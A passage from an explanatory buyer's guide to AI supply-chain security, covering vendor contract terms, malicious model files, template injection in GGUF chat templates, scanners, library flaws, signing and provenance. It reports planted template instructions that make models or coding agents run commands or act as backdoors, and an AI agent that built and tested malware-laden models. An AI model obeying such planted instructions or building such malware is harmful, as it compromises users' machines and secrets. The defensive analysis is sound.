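Federal purchasing rules come closer to what the shop needs, although they bind only government agencies. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-22, which requires agencies' contracts to forbid vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. Memorandum M-26-04, from December 2025, requires agencies to obtain from language model vendors a usage policy, a model or system card, user guidance and a way to report bad outputs. A supplier that has written these documents for the government has little reason to withhold them from other customers.

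### The contract terms that matter

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies advise buyers to put security requirements in the contract and to write down each party's responsibilities. Seven terms matter most for the shop.

| Term | What to ask for | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Training | No training on the shop's e-mails or the model's answers without written consent | A model can repeat parts of its training data to strangers |
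| Retention | A fixed number of days, with every exception named | Nobody can steal e-mails that the supplier has deleted |
| Subcontractors | A current list, and notice before a new one starts | The supplier's own cloud host may hold the same e-mails |
| Changes and retirement | Exact versions, and notice longer than the shop needs to test a replacement | Test results don't carry over to a new version |
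| Incidents | Notice within a set time, say 48 hours | Customers can't protect themselves from a leak they haven't heard of |
| Testing | Written permission to attack its own assistant | Standard terms often forbid attempts to get past safeguards, and the supplier might close the account |
| Exit | Export of the logs, written confirmation of deletion, and a few months of continued service | The shop has to keep answering e-mails while it switches |

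Each promise has exceptions, which are often the part worth reading. A court can override a retention period. In May 2025, a US judge in *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said at the time that the order didn't affect API customers with a zero-retention agreement, because there was nothing to preserve. A government order usually overrides a notice period too, so a notice period wouldn't have kept Claude Fable 5 running in June 2026.

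Compensation is also smaller than buyers tend to assume. Many standard contracts limit the supplier's liability to the past twelve months' fees. If the shop pays $300 a month under such a contract, it could recover at most $3,600, however much the leak cost. For a small company, the contract is mainly useful for what it requires the supplier to do before a leak.

The buyer can attach the supplier's questionnaire answers to the contract and have the supplier warrant that they are true, which makes a false answer a breach of contract. The answers are no easier to check, but the supplier's lawyers have a reason to review them before they are sent.

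### Buyers who can't negotiate

A large supplier won't rewrite its contract for a shop that pays $300 a month, but the shop can choose between standard contracts. A product's business terms commonly rule out training on customer data even when its consumer terms allow it, so staff who paste customers' e-mails into a personal account lose that protection. If the shop already buys hosting from a cloud company that sells access to the model, its existing contract may cover the model too.

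The law also sets some terms for a small buyer. When a supplier handles personal data for a buyer subject to the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, Article 28 requires a contract under which the supplier follows the buyer's instructions, gives notice of new subcontractors, deletes or returns the data at the end and allows audits. Large suppliers have a standard agreement that covers these terms. The buyer must report a serious leak to the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, but the supplier has no fixed deadline for telling the buyer and must only do so "without undue delay".

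If the supplier won't make a promise, the shop can reduce how much it depends on that promise. For example, the shop's software could replace names and home addresses with placeholders before sending an e-mail to the model, then restore them in the reply. The supplier's retention period would then matter much less.

Whoever downloads an open-weight model such as Cedar gets a licence, which typically disclaims all liability, but no contract. If the shop runs the model itself, it doesn't need most of the seven terms, because the developer has no access to the e-mails and no control over the shop's copy. A buyer who wants someone to hold responsible can use a cloud host, which will sign a contract for the service, but rarely for the behaviour of weights it didn't train.

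The shop does lose information, because Article 53 exempts free and open-source models from the documentation duty unless they are powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk". Developers of exempt models must still publish a summary of the training data. The exemption applies only if the licence lets people use, modify and distribute the model, so models under the new Chinese licences that require large companies to negotiate separately may not qualify.

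For high-risk systems, the amended Article 25 exempts publishers of open-source components from the written agreement, unless the component is a general-purpose model. Someone who builds a hiring tool on a general-purpose model's downloaded weights will therefore need an agreement with a developer who may not know the tool exists. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for contracts between providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers, which could help if developers are willing to sign them. The builder has until December 2027 to ask for an agreement, and to pick another model if the developer doesn't reply.

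## How can a model file attack the computer that loads it?

If the shop runs Cedar itself, the first danger arises when a program loads the model, before the assistant reads any e-mail. Loading means reading the downloaded files and rebuilding the network in the computer's memory. Any commands hidden in the files run during this step, with the same rights as the loading program. On the shop's server, such code could probably read the passwords for the customer database and the payment system. A buyer that calls a supplier's API never loads the files, so the host bears this risk.

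### Pickle files

Pickle is the Python language's standard way of saving an object from memory to a file. PyTorch, one of the main machine-learning toolkits, uses it for model files with names ending in .bin, .pt or .pth. A pickle file looks like stored data, but it is really a list of instructions for rebuilding the object. Loading works like this:

1. Python reads the instructions one at a time and keeps the intermediate results on a pile.
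2. Most instructions only put a number or a piece of text on the pile, or combine the top few items into a list.
3. One kind of instruction looks up a function by name in any Python library on the computer.
4. Another kind calls that function with values from the pile and puts the result back.
5. When the instructions run out, the item on top of the pile is the rebuilt object.

Steps 3 and 4 have a legitimate purpose. A model's weights are large arrays of numbers, and the file needs to call a PyTorch function that turns a block of raw numbers into an array of the right shape. But Python's ordinary loader doesn't restrict which functions a file can call, so an attacker can name the function that passes commands to the operating system and supply a command. Python then runs the command while loading the model. The remaining instructions can still rebuild a working network, so the user may notice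 nothing.

Python's developers can't simply fix this, because calling functions is part of how the pickle format works. They warn users in the documentation not to load pickle files from untrusted sources.

### Code that comes with the model

Many programmers load language models with transformers, a Hugging Face library that contains code for common network designs. If a model has an unusual design, its package includes Python code, and an entry in the configuration file points to it. The library is supposed to block this code unless the programmer turns on the trust_remote_code option. With the option on, the library downloads the Python files and runs them with the programmer's full permissions, without checking what they do.

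*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel et al., 2026) measured how common custom code is on five model-sharing sites. On Hugging Face, 36,697 of 2,107,935 repositories (the folders where publishers keep their models), or 1.74%, contained it. These included reputable models such as DeepSeek-R1. On two much smaller sites, PyTorch Hub and OpenMMLab, all 42 repositories relied on custom code.

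About 67,000 of the 128,000 Python files could run during loading, and the researchers then scanned these with several tools that look for insecure code. They found much more careless programming than signs of attack. Bandit raised at least one warning for 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but 78% of its warnings concerned one minor habit in checking for errors. Semgrep flagged 4.6% of these repositories, mostly for unsafe pickle loading and for functions that execute text as code.

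Careless code still matters to a buyer. Bandit's most common medium-severity warning was for code that downloads something else from Hugging Face without specifying which version. A programmer at the shop could find such code harmless and approve it, but a week later the same code could download a different file.

Siddiq and colleagues also read about 600 online discussions of the option and found that many users misunderstood it. Some thought it only let the library read a model's description. As of October 2025, Hugging Face was the only one of the five sites with a documented system for scanning every upload, and none of them ran custom code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage code can do.

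The shop's simplest policy is to leave the option off and choose a model that doesn't need it, which rules out fewer than 2% of the repositories on Hugging Face. If Cedar needs it, a programmer should read the files and pin the exact version.

### Keras models

Keras, another widely used toolkit, saves a model as an archive whose main part is a text description of the network's layers. But a developer can put any Python function into a Keras "Lambda" layer, and the archive then contains that function's compiled code. Keras blocks such code by default through a setting named "safe mode", but the setting doesn't cover the older .h5 format, which can also contain code.

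Loading methods advertised as secure can still let a model run an attacker's code. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) found six previously unknown flaws of this kind, including the first officially recorded flaws in Keras's safe mode. They also surveyed people who work with machine learning and found that describing these methods as secure made users trust them more than they should.

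*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the ways safe mode has failed. In one, an attacker could make Keras misuse functions already on the computer while it built the layers, without needing to store any code in the archive. In the other, a model could make Keras switch safe mode off during loading.

### Chat templates and the Malspark scan

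GGUF is a popular format for compressed models that people run on their own machines, with programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio. A GGUF file contains the weights, the settings and the chat template. These programs run the template in a restricted engine without access to Python, so the template can't start other software. But it controls the text that the model receives, which users don't see in the chat window.

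Whoever edits the template can therefore add instructions to every conversation. If the shop downloads a volunteer's compressed copy of Cedar, a line in the template could make the model grant refunds in response to a trigger phrase, as a backdoor would, without any change to the weights. Models in other formats also have chat templates, usually in a separate file.

In July 2025, the security company Pillar Security demonstrated hidden instructions in GGUF templates, and attackers have since used them. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan for the Malspark project that covered all 3,273,389 public repositories on Hugging Face on November 26, 2026. The scan found five malicious models from two accounts, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total by the next day.

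An account named Mir2k had published two of the five. It uploaded them on November 22 and 24 with clean templates and a Windows program added after the weights. Software that loads GGUF files reads only the parts that the file's header lists, so it ignored the program and the models worked normally. On November 26, the account replaced both templates. The new ones instructed the model to begin every answer with a command for PowerShell, Windows' command-line tool. If a user pasted in the command, it would extract the hidden program from the model file and start it. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the program could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes, take pictures with the webcam and mine cryptocurrency.

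The other account, timdedid, published three identical models aimed at users of programming agents. If a message contained "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction to download and run a script. An agent with permission to run commands might obey without anyone pasting anything. Düzgün's team could not obtain the script, so what it did is unknown.

Probably far fewer than 2,428 people were harmed, although Düzgün's title refers to victims. Hugging Face counts downloads, and one person may download a model several times. Anyone who got a Mir2k model before November 26 received the program without the template that activates it. ThreatRoundup also points out that loading the five models is not enough for the attack to work, because it needs a careless user or an agent with too much freedom.

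Antivirus software and pickle scanners did not flag the files. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that Hugging Face later disabled all five models, but by then the download count had reached 2,807. A copy of one timdedid model was still available on Ollama, another site for sharing models.

A company that reviewed only the November 25 template would have found nothing wrong, and an automatic update would have brought in the hostile one a day later. Pinning the model's version prevents such an update. The company can also write or review a template itself and have its software use that one instead of the one in the model file.

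### Malicious models made by an AI agent

The security company JFrog described a different attack in the same week. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), a new Hugging Face account published what looked like a small version of Meta's Llama on November 24. Instead of weights, its files contained code for stealing passwords and keys. The package could run that code through custom Python files, two pickle files, or a chat template designed to break out of the template engine.

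Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the machine that had produced it and sent that machine's secrets to Hugging Face. The secrets included an API key, a database password and a task list. From these, JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent named ARTEX, running on GPT-5.4, had built and tested the model. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent. Five hours later, the same account published a second model under a new name. It contained only code, with no weight files, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The site disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

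On up-to-date software, two of the three routes would have failed. PyTorch 2.6 and later versions block such pickle files by default, and transformers runs templates in a restricted engine, although some model servers don't. The custom code would still have worked for anyone who had turned on trust_remote_code. It sent the stolen data to a repository on Hugging Face, so a firewall that allows all traffic to the site would not have stopped the transfer.

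The attack was clumsy, but the speed of improvement is more worrying. An agent went from a model with obvious warning signs to one with none in only an afternoon.

### What safetensors covers

Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to replace pickle for storing weights. A safetensors file consists of a header, which lists the name, shape and position of each array, followed by the numbers. It has no instructions that could call a function. Düzgün adds that the standard loader rejects a file unless the listed arrays fill it exactly, so an attacker can't append a program as Mir2k did. In 2023, Hugging Face and two other organizations had the security firm Trail of Bits audit the format. The auditors found no way for a file to run code, but they found missing checks, which the developers then added.

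An attacker could still hide malware in a model's weights. EvilModel, a 2021 paper, showed how to write malware into the weights' least significant digits. The malware stays inactive unless another program extracts and runs it.

The larger gap is that safetensors protects only the weights, while the configuration, chat template and any custom code come in other files. JFrog's second model had no weights, so requiring safetensors would not have protected anyone who ran its code. Requiring the format is sensible for the shop because it deals with the pickle problem, but the shop would still need to check the rest of the package.

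If a publisher offers only pickle files, an engineer can load them once on an isolated machine and save the weights as safetensors. Everyone else then uses the converted copy.

### How well scanners and restricted loaders work

Digregorio and colleagues compared several tools on 334 pickle-based models that earlier researchers had assembled to test the PickleBall loader. Under the earlier researchers' labels, with one correction, 80 were malicious. Digregorio and colleagues considered 21 of those harmless, mainly because they only printed a message. The table gives results for the first set of labels, with results for the revised labels in brackets.

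| Tool | How it works | Harmless models flagged or blocked | Malicious models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Compares files with known dangerous patterns | 6.3% (12.7%) | 8.8% (8.5%) |
| Fickling | Allows only functions from a hand-made list of trusted libraries | 37.8% (42.5%) | 0% (0%) |
| PyTorch's weights-only mode | Allows only arrays and basic types of data | 37.8% (42.5%) | 0% (0%) |
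| PickleBall | Allows only what the library that made the model needs | 20.5% (26.5%) | 0% (0%) |
| ModelTracer | Watches the load for a few suspicious actions | 0.4% (0.4%) | 47.5% (28.8%) |
| RE-MOAT | Watches the load for any unexpected action | 0% (0%) | 26.2% (0%) |

RE-MOAT, built by Digregorio and colleagues, looks perfect only under their own labels. The first set of labels suits a buyer better. Printing a message harms nobody, as they point out, but a buyer deciding whether to admit a file would surely want to reject one that runs unexplained code, even if this copy only prints "hello".

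**Pattern scanners** such as ModelScan read a file without running it, so they are fast and take little compute. But they catch only known attacks that someone has written a pattern for. After researchers published one of the Keras flaws in early 2025, Hugging Face added a scanning rule for it from Protect AI. Weeks later, other scanners on the site still didn't flag models that used the flaw.

Scanners also tend to focus on the files that hold a model's weights. Siddiq and colleagues ran four scanners, including ModelScan, on repositories with custom code, and for this reason the scanners reported nothing in the code that could run during loading. The shop would therefore learn little about Cedar's Python files from a clean scan.

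**Loaders that permit only expected functions** block every function that isn't on a list, so they can stop attacks that nobody has seen before. PyTorch's weights-only mode has a very short list, which is why it also refuses many harmless models. PickleBall makes a separate list for each model by analysing the source code of the library that produced the model and working out which functions the file legitimately needs. In this test, that cut the share of harmless models refused from 37.8% to 20.5%.

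Neither loader missed any of the 80 malicious models. By a rule of thumb for tests with no misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 4%, and the attacks in the set were old and well known. Refusals of harmless models are the bigger practical problem, because someone with a deadline will be tempted to switch off a loader that rejects one in five. Both loaders work only on pickle files, and only while the model loads.

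### Watching the load in isolation

RE-MOAT loads the model and records every request the program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file, starting another program or connecting to the internet. This works because nearly every model needs the same few actions to load. Digregorio and colleagues described them all, for three toolkits, in 27 rules derived from 600 harmless models they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face. A model that contacts a remote server while loading from a local disk breaks the rules, whatever method it uses to make the connection.

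The researchers then tested RE-MOAT on 31 demonstration attacks, and it detected them all, including some that act only when the model runs. They also loaded 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face. RE-MOAT flagged 23, and the researchers inspected each one and confirmed that it was malicious. Some ran commands on the computer, and others gave an outsider control of it.

RE-MOAT raised no false alarms, but nobody knows how many malicious files it missed among the other 77,951, because the researchers inspected only those it flagged. They had also excluded the files that needed extra software to run, about 12% of those they collected. An attacker who expects such a test can write code that does nothing harmful while being observed. Digregorio and colleagues knew of no malicious model that did this. The program in Mir2k's files does check for signs of analysis, but a user has to start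 it first.

RE-MOAT would presumably have passed all five Malspark models, because nothing unusual happens when a computer loads them. Catching them requires checking the template and looking for data stored after the weights. Malspark's free tool, gguf-radar, does both without running the model.

Watching behaviour has also worked outside the laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's production systems through the software that processes datasets. Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig said that detection of unusual behaviour, rather than the outer defences, had caught the intrusion (Mascellino, 2026, *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*).

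### Five malicious models or 50,000 flagged ones

Malspark's total of five counts only models that Düzgün had examined and found to be attacks. By April 2025, Protect AI had flagged "unsafe" or "suspicious" issues in far more models on Hugging Face, about 51,700. But a scanner flags a file when it contains something that could do harm, such as an unusual function in a pickle file or a Lambda layer in a Keras model, and most of these have an innocent explanation.

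Because malicious models are rare, even a fairly accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms. If ModelScan had examined the 77,974 files from Hugging Face with the error rates in the table, it would have flagged about 21 of the 23 malicious files and about 4,900 harmless ones, so only one warning in 235 would have been real. The error rates for the whole site may differ from those for a test set, but they would have to be much lower for most warnings to be real. In an extreme case reported by Siddiq and colleagues, YARA, a tool that searches files for known byte patterns, flagged 7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, and 83% of its matches were for a 3D graphics format.

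The scans also covered different attacks. Malspark looked for hostile templates and for programs hidden in GGUF files, so its total presumably leaves out malicious pickle files like the 23 that RE-MOAT found. The total also covers only a single day, so it would not have included JFrog's 13 repositories, which Hugging Face had disabled two days earlier.

Five is therefore a minimum for one type of attack on one date. The 51,700 is not a maximum, since scanners miss some attacks completely. If a scanner flags Cedar, the shop should find out which function or layer caused the warning before rejecting the model. Even if the scanner reports nothing, the shop should limit what the loading program can reach.

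### Flaws in the loading libraries

A buyer who leaves `trust_remote_code` off still depends on the library to enforce that setting. In 2026, researchers showed that two of Hugging Face's most popular libraries had failed to do so.

An attacker could exploit the flaw in transformers by adding one line to a model's configuration file. The library copied every entry in that file into its own internal settings, including some that outsiders were not supposed to control. One of these settings can name a repository with faster code for part of the network. If an attacker named a repository there, the library downloaded its code and ran it without any warning, even with trust_remote_code off. Using safetensors would not have prevented the attack, because it didn't involve the weights.

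Pluto Security's *unauthenticated remote code execution in huggingface transformers via config injection* describes a flaw the company found in versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x of the library. Hugging Face fixed the flaw in version 5.3.0 on March 4, 2026, about six months after introducing it. Pluto Security counts 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions in that period. But the flaw worked only on computers that also had an optional add-on, which was downloaded about 1.7 million times, so the add-on's download count is a better guide to the exposure. Even that count is much higher than the number of computers at risk, because automated systems account for many downloads.

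Almost three months after the fix came out, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads. Pluto Security blames the slow uptake on the release notes, which mentioned the change in one inconspicuous line.

The flaws in diffusers, a library for models that generate images, came from a misplaced check for custom code. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026) explains that the library ran this check in the step that downloads a model, not in the later step that runs the code. A model loaded without the download step, such as one already on the computer's disk, could therefore run its code unchecked.

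In a related flaw, the library checked a set of files and then loaded them from a folder whose contents could change in between, according to Enginsight's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026). Mascellino reports that the gap lasted about 0.3 seconds in tests by Zafran, the security company that investigated the flaws. An attacker could rarely time a change to hit one particular victim, but the owner of a popular model could change its files briefly and attack whoever was downloading it at that moment. Hugging Face moved the check to the loading step in version 0.38.0, released on May 1. Zafran also reported a similar flaw in transformers, and Hugging Face's security team had acknowledged it by late July.

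None of these accounts describes an attacker using the flaws before they were fixed. But they show that a setting inside the library can't be the only protection, because the library may have a flaw. Installing updates promptly fixes known flaws. For unknown ones, Jeremy Powell, head of security at the software company Sumo Logic, recommends defences he calls "the unglamorous ones", such as controlling outgoing traffic, separating systems from one another and looking after passwords.

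For the shop, that means loading Cedar on a machine that holds no passwords and can download from Hugging Face but not upload to it. If someone had loaded JFrog's fake Llama on that machine with trust_remote_code enabled, the code would have run, but it would have found no passwords to steal and could not have sent anything to the attacker's repository.

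## How can a buyer verify who published a model and that it is unchanged?

If the shop runs Cedar itself, it has to make sure it downloads the files Cedar's developer released. On a model hub, a model's address is just an account name followed by a model name, such as "cedar-labs/cedar-30b", and attackers can exploit people's trust in both names.

### Fake and recycled names

In May 2026, an account called Open-OSS published a model named "privacy-filter" on Hugging Face, using the name of a real OpenAI model and copying its description almost word for word. The impostor added an instruction to run one of two files. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) explains that on Windows these files fetched a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets, and that the attacker had named the function that started the theft "verify checksum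 integrity".

The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both numbers almost certainly inflated, since 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the model had names that looked computer-generated. The attackers probably automated some of the downloads to raise the model's ranking, according to heise online's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository*. The download count is also a poor guide to the number of victims because the files did no harm until someone ran them on Windows. Since attackers can fake popularity, the shop shouldn't treat a high download count as a sign that a model is genuine.

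An attacker can also take over a publisher's real account name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), from Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research team, showed that anyone could register a Hugging Face account name after its owner had deleted the account. The researchers found models under such names in Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. As a demonstration, they registered some of the names, uploaded their own models under the old titles and deployed them through both services. Each time, code hidden in the model gave them access to the environment that ran it. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models by names anyone could claim.

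Deleting an account usually causes an error that somebody may notice, because programs can no longer find the model. Transferring the model to a new owner is riskier because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so programs keep working. If the old owner later deletes its account and an attacker registers the account name, the redirect stops and programs download the attacker's model without an error.

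Google now scans daily for models whose owners have disappeared and blocks their deployment. Saraf and Balassiano advise buyers to request an exact version by the long code that Hugging Face assigns to each change, and to keep their own copies of important models. Both precautions protect the buyer only if the first download was genuine.

### Four kinds of evidence

A buyer can check a download against four kinds of evidence.

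| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Matching hash | The file is identical to the one from which someone computed the hash | Who made the file |
| Valid signature | A particular publisher approved exactly these files | Whether the files are safe |
| Signed provenance | Which system made the model, and from which recorded inputs | Whether the inputs were harmless and the record honest |
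| AI bill of materials | What its author lists as the model's ingredients | Whether the list is true and complete |

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The most common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and the slightest change to the file produces a completely different result. For example, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a buyer can check a 60-gigabyte model by comparing 64 characters.

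Hugging Face shows hashes for large files, which help detect a damaged download. But if an attacker gets into the developer's account and replaces a file, the site shows the new file's hash. The buyer therefore needs a way to confirm that the hash came from the developer without relying on that account.

### Signing and verifying a model

A digital signature provides that link. The publisher computes it with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard way to sign a whole model package. It can be used with Sigstore, a free signing service, as follows:

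1. The publisher's software lists all the files in the package and computes a hash for each.
2. The publisher logs in to Sigstore with an existing account, for instance at Google or Microsoft. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties this identity to a new key and expires after about ten minutes.
3. The software signs the whole list with the key and saves the list and signature in a separate file, so the model files don't change.
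4. Sigstore records the signature in a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed.
5. The buyer's software checks the signature and the identity behind it, computes the hashes again from the downloaded files and compares them with the list.

Because the key is short-lived, the publisher has no permanent key for a thief to steal. The publisher can also check the log for signatures that someone else made in its name. A company can instead use OMS with its own long-term keys, which it then has to protect.

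CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends verifying a model right after downloading it and again just before loading it. The second check detects changes made on the buyer's own computers.

Suppose an attacker gets into the hub account of Cedar's developer and adds one line to the configuration file. With the flaw in the transformers library described earlier, one line was enough to run hostile code. The shop's software would find this (with invented hashes, shortened to four characters):

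| File | Hash in the signed list | Hash of the downloaded file | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7c1e | 7c1e | Yes |
| Configuration | a40b | 19f2 | **No** |
| Tokenizer | 52d8 | 52d8 | Yes |
| Chat template | e316 | e316 | Yes |

A single mismatch makes the verification fail. The attacker could write 19f2 into the list, but then the signature would no longer match it. If he signed the altered list himself, the signature would be mathematically valid, but under his identity instead of the developer's.

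Open-OSS could have put a valid signature on its fake model under its own name, so the shop must decide in advance whose signature it will accept. It should get that identity from the developer's own website rather than from the model's page on the hub.

The signature also has to cover the whole package. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) tested an attack through templates against the common practice of signing only some files, such as the weights. The signature check didn't stop the attack because it didn't cover the altered files. Signing and checking every file would have prevented it, but publishers on open hubs rarely do this because they treat templates and configuration files as user-editable. The shop should also reject any file that isn't on the signed list, or an attacker could add one.

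Even a complete and valid signature doesn't show that Cedar is safe. Its developer could sign a model that contains a backdoor, knowingly or not, and every check above would still pass.

### What provenance adds

A signature identifies who approved the files but not where they came from. If an attacker had altered Cedar inside the developer's systems before anyone signed it, the signature would still be genuine. Provenance is meant to add a record of how the files were produced.

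For ordinary software, the main framework is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a set of industry guidelines that organizations can adopt in steps. At the first build level, the producer supplies a record of how it built the program. At the second, a hosted build service creates and signs the record. At the third, the service must be secure enough that the project's own programmers can't easily forge the record. A buyer can then check that a program came from the published source code and not from a programmer's infected laptop.

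Google (2023) suggested treating the training of a model as a build, with data and training code as its inputs. The comparison works for record-keeping, but not for checking the record. Anyone with a program's source code can often rebuild the program and compare hashes. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that volunteers have made this possible for over 96% of the packages in one version of Debian, a free operating system. Hardly any buyer could repeat the training of a large model, because it takes weeks on thousands of chips and the data is often secret. Even a developer that repeated its own training would normally get different weights, because the chips add numbers in varying order and round them slightly differently.

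The alternative is to trust a record made during training. Some chips can sign a statement of which program they ran on which inputs, so the buyer relies on the chip instead of the developer's word. This isn't yet routine for models. An October conference talk announced by OpenSSF (2026) describes AI models as still outside established provenance frameworks and lists unverifiable training environments among the gaps.

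### Compressed copies

Liu and Tsai show that provenance can be missing even for compression, a much simpler step than training. When a volunteer compresses a model, the developer's signature on the original doesn't cover the compressed copy. The volunteer can sign the copy, but that signature shows only who made it, not whether they tampered with it. To confirm that the copy came from the original, a buyer would have to repeat the compression and get an identical file.

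In August 2026, the researchers examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded Hugging Face repositories for GGUF, the compressed format discussed earlier. None recorded all the information this test requires, partly because GGUF has no field for the software settings used in the compression. Only 19 of the model descriptions named the version of the compression program.

Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate eight files from four unusually well-documented repositories. They could reproduce only one from the published information alone. When they added two missing details, they reproduced seven on a standard PC processor. The details were how strongly the volunteer had compressed each part of the network and a compiler setting that decides whether the computer rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. These rounding differences are harmless, but they change the file's hash,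 so a buyer who compares hashes can't tell them from tampering. In one test, fixing the compiler setting made the files identical on two kinds of processor, with no measurable loss of quality.

Volunteers could therefore solve the compression problem by publishing a little more information. Until they do, the shop can avoid it by downloading the developer's signed original and doing the compression itself.

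### The AI bill of materials

A bill of materials is useful when someone finds a problem in an ingredient. If researchers discover that a certain dataset contains poisoned examples, a company with good records can search for every model trained on it. A shortened entry for Cedar might look like this in CycloneDX, one of the two main formats:

```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "cedar-30b",
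  "version": "4f1c9e2",
  "supplier": { "name": "Cedar Labs" },
  "licenses": [ { "license": { "id": "Apache-2.0" } } ],
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [
      { "type": "machine-learning-model", "name": "cedar-base" }
    ]
  },
  "modelCard": {
    "modelParameters": {
      "datasets": [
        { "type": "dataset", "name": "support-dialogues-v2" }
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

"Pedigree" names the model the developer built this one from, and "datasets" lists the training data. A full entry would also include hashes, so the shop can match the record to its files. If Cedar Labs signs the record, it can't later deny making these statements, but they may still be false.

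The other main format is SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) finds that SPDX and CycloneDX have comparable core capabilities and that organizations usually choose according to their own priorities. CycloneDX, from OWASP, is the standard ECMA-424 and can hold a model's description inside the model's entry, as above. SPDX is the standard ISO/IEC 5962:2021, but that edition predates the AI and dataset sections, which version 3.0 added in 2024. A buyer that must follow the ISO standard should therefore check which version its tools support. The shop can use whichever format its security scanner reads.

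Government guidance is more developed for software than for AI. In August 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a draft that added a hash and a licence for each component to the minimum contents of a software bill of materials. The G7's cybersecurity working group published a paper the same year on extending these lists to AI. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is binding and, from December 2027, requires manufacturers to draw up a software bill of materials covering at least the main components of their products. They don't have to publish it, and the law doesn't specify what to record about a model's training data. The shop should therefore ask its help-desk vendor for the bill of materials and for the model's name and version.

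### How many models have usable records

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an OWASP tool to generate bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and the highest was 69. 73% of the bills included a licence and 39% named a dataset, but only 211 contained a meaningful description of the model.

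The score is a rough measure because it counts completed fields without checking whether the entries are correct, and some fields, such as a model's degree of autonomy, were empty in every record. Still, the missing datasets are a problem for anyone who needs to trace poisoned data.

Less popular models have even poorer records. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 1.9 million Hugging Face models, with no minimum number of downloads, and found that 7.1% declared their training datasets. It also found that 29.6% named a parent model, but this figure is harder to interpret because a model trained from scratch has no parent.

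Signatures are rare too, though recent counts are hard to find. Jiang and colleagues (2023) and Schorlemmer and colleagues (2024) found that fewer than 2% of Hugging Face models used the site's own option for signing uploads. Both studies predate OMS. For comparison, *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.6% of 5.9 billion recorded code changes. NVIDIA, the main exception among model publishers, has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

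### Why so few publishers sign

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) attributes gaps in model provenance to how models are made. Dozens of parties may contribute to one system, developers keep modifying it, and no efficient method ties training data to the models derived from it. These conditions explain missing lineage records better than missing signatures, because a publisher can sign a finished package with a single command. In CoSAI's paper, NVIDIA calls adding signatures to its publishing process "seamless", but NVIDIA helped write the standard and has more engineers than most publishers.

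Incentives are probably a bigger obstacle. Publishers do the work of signing, but buyers get most of the benefit, and few of them insist on signatures. As long as most genuine models are unsigned, a missing signature doesn't look suspicious, so an impostor loses nothing by leaving it out.

Model hubs could change this by verifying signatures and displaying the result, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* suggests. Google also proposed in 2023 that hubs put a badge on signed models. CoSAI sees limited value in this for buyers because they should verify the signature themselves anyway. But most people who download a model will never run that check, and they would at least see a badge. The badge would have to name the signer, because Open-OSS could also have signed its model and received one.

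If Cedar has no signature, the shop can follow the link from the developer's own website to the hub, download an exact version and sign a list of the files' hashes with its own key. The shop can then detect any change since that day, but it can't show that the first download was genuine.

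## Can a backdoor hidden in the weights be found before deployment?

Cedar's files may contain a backdoor even if they are genuine and free of hostile code, because a backdoor consists of ordinary weights. Researchers can now find some common kinds of backdoor in models they can download. No method finds every kind, so a clean scan lowers the risk but doesn't remove it.

### How a model learns a backdoor

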